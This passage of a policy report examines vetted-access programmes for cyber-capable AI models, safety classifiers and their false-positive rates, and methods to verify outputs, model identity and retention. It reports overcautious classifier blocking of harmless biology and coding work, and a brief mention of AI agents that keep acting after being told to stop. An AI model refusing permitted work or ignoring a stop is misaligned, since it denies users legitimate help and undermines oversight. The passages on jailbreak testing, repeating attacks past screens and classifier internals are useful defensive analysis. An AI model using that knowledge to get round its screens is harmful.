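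Both companies have taken some steps in this direction. OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits to defenders when it launched its programme. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Many of these organisations would not have started using the model through vetting alone.

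Biology needs a somewhat different arrangement. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security nonprofit, published a framework for managed access to biological AI tools, which are specialised models such as those that help design proteins. University groups build many of these tools. A group of six researchers can't run a verification department, and its peers expect it to publish its tools. But most people who do advanced biology work in institutions that already know them and often have safety committees, so a developer can rely on those institutions for much of the proof of standing. Developers can rely on institutions less in computer security, because some very good researchers there work alone and publish under pseudonyms.

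### The programmes in force

A trusted access programme gives vetted users abilities that the provider blocks for everyone else. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Security teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only part of the programme. In April, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) set out the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It named 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or investment firms. OpenAI also wanted to reach smaller groups, which are harder to verify than large companies like these and have fewer security staff to spare.

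In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explained how the Blue and Red levels differ technically. Daybreak Blue removes the safeguards that screen security requests to OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Approved individuals and organisations can use both levels. OpenAI says it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations, which are formal statements the applicant signs.

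GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires a further approval step. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. According to the directory listing *GPT-6-Cyber* (TrustList, 2026), an organisation needs Daybreak Red access and then separate approval for this model, though OpenAI plans to extend it to all Red customers.

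Alongside Project Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program, which at first had a single level of access and loosened the safeguards on weaker models for vetted professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded the program to three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Existing Glasswing members were to move into the highest tier without a new review for current models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
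|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

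For Defense Access, an organisation only has to attest to some basic security controls, in addition to the usual identity check and description of its work. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm with no accreditation or CVE credit needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants who fall short of a higher tier may still get a lower one while they wait.

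Anthropic enforces some of these limits in software. If a company's red team exceeds the size limit, all the company's workspaces lose their special access until the team is back under it. Every tier also prohibits certain uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

The same approach now extends to biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program dates from September 2026, and the company lists it in its usage policy, alongside the cyber programme, as a way to apply for adjusted safeguards in dual-use work. Anthropic also tells users in the policy that being blocked does not in itself mean they have broken a rule. Researchers might otherwise worry that a refused question about a pathogen had counted against them.

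The hospital's engineer would probably need only the lowest tier, which covers checking whether a flaw is real. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure belong in that tier too. If the hospital wanted to write attack code against its own network, it would have to hire an accredited firm or build a team that could pass the Red Team checks, and few hospitals have such a team.

### How much an approval unlocks

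OpenAI's August announcement includes a test of what each level of access changes. The company put together a set of requests for advanced security work, such as getting around a login or chaining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often each model responded. The test did not measure how well the models did the work.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | 1.5% |
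| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here. It removes the screens around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model was trained to refuse this kind of work and still turned down 98% of the requests. OpenAI recommends Blue for more routine defence, where the screens may well have been the main obstacle. Red users get a model with different training, which completed about 95% of the requests.

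One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A thief with those cookies can sometimes get into the owner's accounts without a password, but a tester hired by a client to imitate a thief also has a use for the program. Of the models OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with the request.

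The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, already had much of the skill. It did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model's sometimes shorter reports. Sol also did better in the standard setting of a difficult attack-writing test, although the specialised model did better on another. On these tasks, a Red user's advantage over the public is therefore largely that the model is readier to help, and that depends on OpenAI's decision about the applicant.

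The 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber meant that honest users who had already been vetted still had about four in ten of these requests refused. Security researchers complained, and OpenAI trained the next model to refuse less. But the refusals had also been a second barrier against dishonest users who passed vetting. That barrier is now mostly gone, so preventing misuse depends far more on the application and the monitoring that follows it.

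These are OpenAI's own figures for requests it chose, and other requests would give different percentages, but the gap between 2% and 95% is so wide that a large difference would probably remain. Mistakes in vetting are also becoming more dangerous. According to TrustList's entry, which relays OpenAI's results second-hand, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on a test of breaking into remote targets through known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI raised its cybersecurity risk rating from "High" to "Critical". Requiring an extra approval on top of Red is a reasonable response to the higher risk.

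### Hard cases for vetting

The early signs for independent researchers with no institution are good, up to a point. AppSec Santa (2026), a security researcher's site, reports that Claude blocked the researcher's work one morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. The speed is welcome, but it also suggests that in a few hours a provider can do little more than confirm an applicant's name and read a description.

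The low tier limits the damage from a wrong decision, but it also limits honest researchers. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a freelancer with forty CVE credits doesn't qualify, while a testing firm can support its application with a single recent credit in its own name. The freelancer has no employer, and Anthropic relies on employers because they run background checks, control the devices and can dismiss people. OpenAI, by contrast, lets approved individuals get Daybreak Red. A professional body might be able to vouch for people who work alone, and an anonymous credential could let it do so without giving the provider their names.

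Someone who steals an approved account gets the access its owner was approved for. The best protection is to make accounts hard to steal, and the providers have been fairly thorough about this. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts. A user needs one of these small physical devices to sign in, and a fake login page can't copy it.

API keys, the strings of characters that a program sends with each request, are a weaker point because anyone with a copy can use them. For Defense Access, Anthropic makes keys expire within seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December. The higher tiers already require organisations to turn keys off. Programs must instead prove where they are running to receive a short-lived pass. A thief can still take over a computer on which the user has already signed in. Anthropic requires malware protection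 on devices for its top tier, but it mostly relies on organisations to attest that they have such controls. Ordinary security engineering can probably do more about this case than about the other three.

**A user who was honest when approved may later turn malicious** because they are angry, in debt or under threat. Background checks cover only past conduct, and a certificate remains valid even if its holder's intentions change. The user limits on the higher tiers help a little, because they reduce the number of people who could turn malicious and make it easier for an employer to know them all.

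OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set", and OpenAI also advises teams to specify which systems the model may touch. These safeguards can help keep an AI agent from wandering from the test network into somebody else's. They don't protect against malicious researchers, who can include other people's systems in the scope they set.

The remaining safeguard is to monitor how approved people use the model and cut off those who misuse it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Vetting does help here, because the provider knows whom it is cutting off, and people who have handed over a passport may be less likely to misuse the model. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which specialists accept closer surveillance in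 return for Claude without its filters. Some blocks remain, but specialists do make a trade of this kind, and the provider may watch most closely the users who have proved the most about themselves.

**An applicant from a country the provider distrusts.** In October an Anthropic help page listed some of the company's reasons for turning organisations away, including the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations whose main customers are military, intelligence or law enforcement bodies. In the December version of the page, Anthropic leaves out these reasons and tells rejected applicants they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence.

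Stronger evidence about an applicant won't help with compelled access. In such a country, the state can order a hospital's engineer to hand over the account, however honest the engineer is and however clean the hospital's record. This is a serious reason for refusal, but it punishes people for something they can't change. The provider also has other motives to refuse. Techzine notes that Anthropic has long worried about foreign competitors, particularly from China, copying its models. Applicants who are refused can't tell which concern was behind the decision. The US government's role in reviewing the top tier won't reassure many foreign applicants either, after the June order that cut off users by nationality.

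An applicant's country is also a poor guide to danger. A state that wants access can set up a testing company in a country Anthropic trusts, hire two certified testers and wait the year required of new firms. A hospital cannot do this. If Anthropic rejects the hospital, both it and the government that Anthropic was worried about can still use public models where they are available, or download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

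## What makes an output verified

A user who passes vetting can still receive an answer that is harmful, wrong, or written by a different model from the one they asked for. A provider that promises to share only "verified" outputs may have dealt with only one of these problems, and dealing with one does little about the other two.

Attack code is among the easiest outputs to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and tries to build attacks on them. Software grades each attack by running it, and varies the memory layout so that a model can't pass by copying a leaked address into its code. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 built attacks that could run any code on the target in 222 of 410 runs. These attacks are dangerous because people can confirm that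 they work without trusting the model.

A harmless answer can easily be wrong. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A screen for harmful content is not designed to catch mistakes such as a wrong date for a treaty.

An answer that provably came from a particular model can also be both dangerous and wrong. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, experts who tested Mythos 5 for chemical weapons risks found some of its plans plausible on paper but also found errors in its arithmetic and molecular notation. The model presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones, and the testers could tell them apart only by recalculating them.

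### Screened outputs

A screen has to examine all traffic while users wait, so the amount of computing it uses matters. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a design that uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run one large classifier on every exchange. Most of the saving comes from screening exchanges first with a detector that needs little computing.

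Anthropic modelled its cyber screen for Fable 5.1 on this design. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A small detector called a probe examines the activations for all traffic and picks out exchanges that look related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then reads only those exchanges, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Hosting the model also lets the provider keep the probe in place, since anyone running their own copy could leave it out.

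To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks from automated testers, giving extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those allow large-scale misuse. For biology, Anthropic writes rules that separate allowed from blocked content and trains the classifier on examples that follow those rules.

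According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers examine files, web search results, the model's memory of earlier conversations and content from connected services, as well as the user's question. If the hospital's engineer asks for a summary of a server log that contains malware, the log could trigger a block even though the request was innocent, and the engineer might not know why.

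After flagging a request, the provider can refuse it, send it to a weaker model or hold the output for a person to review. When Anthropic's apps reroute a request, the conversation stays on the weaker Opus model until the user switches back, which may trigger another block if the original request is still in the conversation. If the user has turned rerouting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

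Human review suits slower work. The security firms that run restricted models for clients already review findings before handing them over, and Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, suggests patches for people to review. In a live chat, an hour's delay would make many answers useless, and the reviewer would have to read whatever the user had written.

Rerouting makes mistakes less harmful to honest users, who get a weaker answer instead of none. It also means that users can still get answers on screened topics. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers fire consistently and Opus responds instead. The screen therefore limits the public to an older model's hacking ability.

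As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged for some requests that it blocked before any output appeared. The charge applied to requests stopped by its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers, but not to those blocked in other categories. Anthropic said the charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives were rarest in the three charged categories. The policy is defensible as a deterrent, but it charges a student whose harmless question is blocked the same as an attacker.

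### How often screens stop harmless work

Published error rates for these screens vary enormously, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025 | Extra refusals in ordinary chatbot traffic | 0.38 percentage points |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026 | Refusals in ordinary chatbot traffic | 0.05% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 sessions with any rerouting | Under 5% |
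| Anthropic, September 2026 | Harmless but sensitive prompts that Fable 5.1 itself refused in the Claude app, without the extra screens | 0.34% |

Fable's figure of under 5% is up to a hundred times the rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Part of the gap arises because Fable's figure is per session, and a session can contain many requests. Fable's classifiers also cover most of offensive security and, at launch, covered nearly all of biology, whereas those in the research papers looked for a narrow range of weapons-related content. Because the 5% includes requests that Anthropic meant to block, it measures how often users notice the screens rather than the false-positive rate.

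Even a very low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a serious attempt at misuse, and a classifier catches every such attempt but also flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would flag one attacker and about five innocent people. If only one conversation in 100,000 were such an attempt, it would flag about 50 innocent people for each attacker. A provider that assumed bad intent behind each flag would usually be wrong.

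The errors also fall heavily on certain subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous test from June 2026, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, which blocked 43 of them. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fable blocked none of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but it blocked 11 of the 15 in virology and all 15 in high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. The sample is small, and the tester deliberately chose several subjects close to those the screens target, so the overall block rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary use. But the classifier blocked more high-school biology than virology, so it was clearly reacting more to the topic than to the danger.

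*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that other users could have it sooner. The company then rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported in August that biology-related rerouting had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly get through. Virology, toxicology and drug design remained blocked because legitimate research in those fields can look just like weapons work. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

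Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are very likely benign. It calls this a safety margin, which means a dangerous request has to look very ordinary to get through. Better classifiers can shrink the margin, but as long as Anthropic keeps one, it will deliberately block some harmless requests.

The margin can affect work with no obvious connection to the danger. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, and attributes it to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cyber content. A programmer would notice a loss of that size. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's cyber screens produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

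Resistance to deliberate attack has to be measured separately. Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across many harmful tasks. Anthropic reports that they found none, though AISI made progress towards one in a short test. For Fable 5.1, the company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. Testers have sometimes got past parts of the screens, which Anthropic does not expect to be perfect.

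An attack that rarely works can still succeed if someone repeats it enough times. After the June block, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier stopped the technique behind the export controls in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says it wants to make attacks slow and costly enough for it to detect them. Such detection depends on reviewing many requests together.

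Finally, an output counts as screened only against the rules in force when it was screened. Anthropic decided that Fable 5.1 could look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. Fable 5 had launched with stricter rules, so the same report could have failed the screen in June and passed it in September. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) says that business customers depend on this control but don't operate it, because Anthropic sets its scope and sensitivity. A hospital that wants protection against anything outside Anthropic's rules has to add its own checks.

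### Checkable outputs

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of an output that recipients can test for themselves. A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier steps under fixed rules. It rejects an invalid step whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The kernel, the part of the checker that makes the final decision, is small enough for experts to inspect closely.

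The reader still has to check that the formal statement means what its author says. A theorem about all numbers with a certain property is trivially true if the property is defined so badly that no number has it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, even though the result would be worthless. But reading one statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

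On 6 October 2026 OpenAI tested how far this kind of trust extends by posting 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About one problem in eleven therefore led to a published result.

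In most fields, anyone who picks the 372 most convincing answers from 4,000 attempts should expect some convincing mistakes among them. A formal check removes this worry, because earlier failed attempts don't affect whether a proof is valid. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. A reader could test the arguments in those roughly 325 manuscripts without knowing anything about the model.

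For the other 400 or so, readers had to rely on ordinary mathematical scrutiny. Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn research, reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker will reject a step that depends on one. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only what people caught within a day, and mistakes in unformalised papers can take much longer to surface.

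The release shows how much good output-only sharing can do when people can check the outputs. Mathematicians could use and build on the results without access to the model, and OpenAI could not take back a proof someone had already downloaded. Claude users had no such protection during the June block. But OpenAI chose the problems, just as DeepMind had chosen the proteins when it shared AlphaFold's predictions, so a mathematician with a different problem gained nothing directly.

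The share of proofs published with code could rise quickly. Anthropic says its 5.2 models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Mathematicians have accepted that proof since the 1990s, so the achievement was translating a long and difficult argument into a form that software can check. If models can do this routinely, providers will have little excuse for publishing important proofs without code.

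**Software patches** have a weaker check. Suppose a model writes a patch for the flaw in the hospital's patient records software. The engineer can first run a test that triggers the flaw and confirm that the old version fails. The patched version should pass that test, as well as the existing tests for everything else the software does. The engineer can do all this on an isolated copy, without patient data and without knowing which model wrote the patch.

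But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A patch might block the one malicious input in the test and leave many similar ones working, or it might slow the system down in a way that no test measures. The risk is greater when the same model writes both the patch and the test, since one misunderstanding can make both wrong. ExploitBench varies the memory layout to avoid a related problem, in which code passes a fixed test merely because it fits that test. A maintainer should therefore add some cases the model has never seen.

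Reports of flaws can include a similar check. Curl's maintainers had to work out for themselves which reports from Anthropic's scans described real vulnerabilities. With an input that reliably crashes the program, maintainers can settle much of that question in seconds. Unfortunately, publishing the input also gives attackers a head start, and more convincing evidence of a flaw is often more dangerous to publish.

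A **zero-knowledge proof** is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. It can let a researcher prove that a program has a security flaw while largely withholding the information needed to exploit it. The statement would be "I know an input that makes this exact version of the program break its security rules." The researcher runs the program on the secret input, records every step of the run in encrypted form, and produces a proof that the steps follow the program's code and end in a violation. The recipient checks the proof against the public code and learns that such an input exists without seeing it.

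*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) showed that this works on real software by presenting zero-knowledge proofs of known flaws in older versions of widely used programs. One was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that could leak private data from a server's memory. To make the proofs practical, the researchers revealed some information about which parts of the program ran, so a recipient might learn roughly where the flaw is.

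An AI provider could use the same approach to warn the public that a product is unsafe while sending the details only to its maker. The warning would be both safer to release and checkable, which is a rare combination in security. However, the flaw would still need to be repaired, and attackers would learn that it exists and is worth searching for. GLM-5.3 needed only published fixes to build working attacks on Firefox, so a proof that pointed attackers to the right program might shorten their search considerably.

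Many of the most valuable outputs have no comparable check. A patient who follows a model's advice and recovers might have recovered anyway, and harm from bad advice may take years to appear. Clinical trials can test whether a drug works on average, but no quick test can establish that it was the right choice for one person. Policy analysis is even harder to check. Advice on whether a city should tax cars depends on forecasts that nobody can verify in advance and on how much people value cleaner air relative to cheaper travel.

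Users can check some parts of such answers. A doctor can look up a dose, and an economist can rerun a calculation, but the judgment that connects the parts can still be poor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology exercises. For example, the model cited literature with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Checking that each cited paper existed would not have revealed these failures.

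For this kind of advice, people fall back on what they know about the source. A doctor might reasonably rely on a model that had done well in careful trials, but only if that model wrote the answer on the screen.

### Attributed outputs

Users have several reasons to doubt which model answered. A dishonest provider can charge for one model and serve a weaker one that costs less to run. A provider can also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which saves money and may slightly change the answers. Customers also often reach models through other companies' products, and Forrester warns that an ordinary software supplier could switch to Fable overnight, before its customers have assessed the change. It advises customers to demand precise disclosure of the models involved.

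Rerouting can also cause confusion without anyone intending to deceive. Anthropic tells users of its apps when another model has answered, but people testing Fable through other software can find it harder to tell. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that before the June block, professional testers couldn't readily tell whether a Mythos-class model or a lesser one was producing their results. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%, so any score published as Fable's would have reflected a different model or none.

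Confusion continued after Fable 5 returned, and in July users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the weights had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

An attribution is incomplete without the model's settings, because even the correct model name can be misleading. *Behold Mythos!* describes Fable 5 at launch as degrading its responses to prompts about building cutting-edge AI. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed this safeguard so that, like the other safeguards, it switched to an Opus model. Before the change, a researcher could have received an answer that Fable had written and still misjudged Fable's capability.

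Outside audits have found signs of substitution in parts of the market. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 produced a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. Fraud could explain the difference, but so could compression or a software error. The results for unofficial resellers look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which offer access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who can't easily buy it directly. It identified 17 such services used across 187 academic papers and audited three in depth. In 45.83% of its identity tests, the service failed to match the model it advertised.

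This suggests that people whom official providers turn away, including applicants in countries the providers distrust, may pay resellers for a famous model and get something else. It is not evidence that the leading developers mislabel their own models.

#### Statistical tests

The simplest kind of audit compares answers. Gao and colleagues sent the same prompts many times to an endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then measured how similar the answers were within each set and between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should resemble each other about as much as answers from the same set do. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically detected a range of alterations about 77% of the time. The test is cheap to run and doesn't require the provider's cooperation.

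Detecting a substituted model by comparing outputs requires a trusted copy, which outsiders don't have for a restricted model. Auditors could run Llama themselves or compare a reseller with OpenAI's official service. But if Anthropic served something else under the name Mythos, outsiders would have no genuine Mythos to compare it with. They could look for sudden changes over time, but that would miss a substitution in place from the first day.

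Selective substitution is also hard to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based on text alone struggled to detect compressed models and providers that swapped models only some of the time. The choice of prompts also matters. An auditor who tested Fable 5 with mathematics and philosophy questions in June would have seen no blocks and learned nothing about how Fable's screens affected biologists.

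#### Recomputation

Someone with the weights can check an answer by running the model again, but requiring an exact match would be too strict, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and models often choose their words partly at random. In *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the provider instead attaches a compact fingerprint of the model's activations to each answer. A verifier feeds the finished text through the claimed model, which is much faster than generating it word by word, and checks whether the activations are close enough to the fingerprint.

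The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. Under output-only access, however, the hospital can't run this check itself, because recomputing a Mythos answer requires the weights, which the developer withholds. A government institute or an independent auditor could do the checking inside the developer's data centre, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

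#### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the hospital check an answer without holding the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights, applied to the hospital's prompt, produced that output. The hospital's software checks the proof. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that checking usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, and that under standard assumptions a provider has only a negligible chance of forging a proof.

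Creating the proof is the slow part. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) could prove the inference process of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. But users expect an answer within seconds, and the strongest models write very long chains of reasoning before they reply. A provider might do better to prove only a random sample of its answers, or those that matter most to the recipient.

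| Method | What it can detect | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Marked differences across many answers | Repeated ordinary queries | Anyone with a trusted copy or reference service |
| Recomputation | A changed model, prompt or precision in one answer | A fast rerun of the finished text | Someone with the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | Any departure from the committed computation | Minutes of extra computing in *zkLLM*, but cheap to check | Anyone who receives the proof |

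Secure enclaves are a faster alternative to full proofs. Their hardware can sign a statement of which software is running, but users have to trust the chip's maker.

Even with a perfect proof, users still have to take some things on trust. The commitment identifies a set of weights, but somebody still has to establish that those weights belong to the model that did well in the medical trials. The proof would also need to cover the provider's hidden instructions and screening software if users want to know about those. Proving how an answer was produced also doesn't prove that it is true. Allen and colleagues draw the same distinction for data from the web, where software can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is correct.

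*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and considers providers who lie about which model they have deployed. Fifteen of these methods use technology already in commercial production, but none rates as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. That should worry governments that hope to verify each other's AI systems under a treaty, though a hospital dealing with a company under an enforceable contract has an easier problem.

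Such a hospital could get much of what it needs from a signed receipt. The provider would digitally sign a record of the prompt, the answer, the model's name and version, and any rerouting. Signing takes very little computation. A dishonest provider could still sign a false record, so the receipt would be much weaker evidence than a cryptographic proof. But the provider couldn't later deny having made the claim, and if a whistleblower or an auditor showed that it was false, the hospital would have written evidence to take to court.

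## What the provider records and who reads it

A signed receipt would give the hospital a record of the model's outputs. The provider keeps its own record, usually a fuller one, because it wants to know what the hospital asked.

Classifiers that judge one request at a time can miss an attack that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator might routinely ask either question, but together they start to look like preparation for a break-in.

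Some patterns take even more history to see. Anthropic's examples are state espionage and extortion with stolen data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that the most sophisticated misuse can involve several accounts as well as several sessions, and that some cases began with a business customer's stolen credentials. If a thief stole the hospital's API key, each request might look like the hospital's normal work, and the sign of theft would be a sudden change in the content or frequency of the account's requests. The provider can notice that change only if it has kept records of earlier use, so this kind of monitoring protects the hospital too.

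There need not be a human culprit at all. OpenAI worries about AI agents that keep acting after their user tells them to stop.

These are good reasons to keep some history, but not necessarily 30 days of full text. An attacker who knows the rule can spread a campaign over two months. A provider could also keep much less, such as a running risk score for each account. But if the classifier behind the score turned out to be wrong, nobody could recheck the score, and an innocent user would have no text to point to.

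### Scanning, storing, reading and disclosing

A provider that monitors conversations can scan them without storing them, or store them without anyone reading them.

When software scans a request and then deletes it, no person learns what it said, and the harm comes mainly from mistakes, such as wrongly blocking an answer or suspending an account. Storage creates a risk even if nobody looks at the data, because a hacker may steal it, a court may demand it, or the provider may change its rules. Human reading does harm immediately, and deleting the text later does not make a reviewer forget an unrepaired flaw or an unpublished idea. Disclosure gives the information to people who can act on it, such as the police, an employer or a competitor.

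Disclosure can also be public. *Anthropic Claims It Stopped Suspected Bioweapons Research Conducted With Claude* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the five biology cases Anthropic announced in September were case studies written by its Threat Intelligence team. One concerned a request to compile a large survey of peptides from animal venom. Venom research also led to the drug captopril, so such a request may be legitimate, and the people involved could be seriously harmed if reviewers misunderstand their work or the write-up reveals who they are.

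Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs after answering. The provider can still scan every request as it arrives. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that promising employees can't see the data is different from promising that the provider's systems can't.

Zero data retention also has exceptions. If a customer turns on prompt caching, which avoids processing the same text twice, Anthropic temporarily stores limited metadata and a hash of the prompt, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't contain the text. A website that the model searches may keep any data it receives. OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review it, regardless of the customer's retention terms.

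### The retention dispute of 2026

Before June 2026, eligible businesses could use any generally available Claude model with zero data retention. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June without that option, requiring prompts and outputs to be stored for 30 days. This did not change consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. Businesses with zero-retention contracts could keep those terms for older models, but had to turn on storage in a separate workspace to use the new ones.

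Many businesses declined to accept the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5. A leak of those questions could ruin the test, even though it would violate nobody's personal privacy.

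Banks, law firms and hospitals had more conventional objections. Anthropic says customers told it that every additional company holding their data means notifying their own clients and rewriting contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they objected even to a small group of approved reviewers at Anthropic, who had no right to see it.

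In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic defended the rule as essential for catching attacks that span many requests. According to Axios, the company also admitted that the rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention on its most capable models. The next day, news leaked that Anthropic would soften its own rule.

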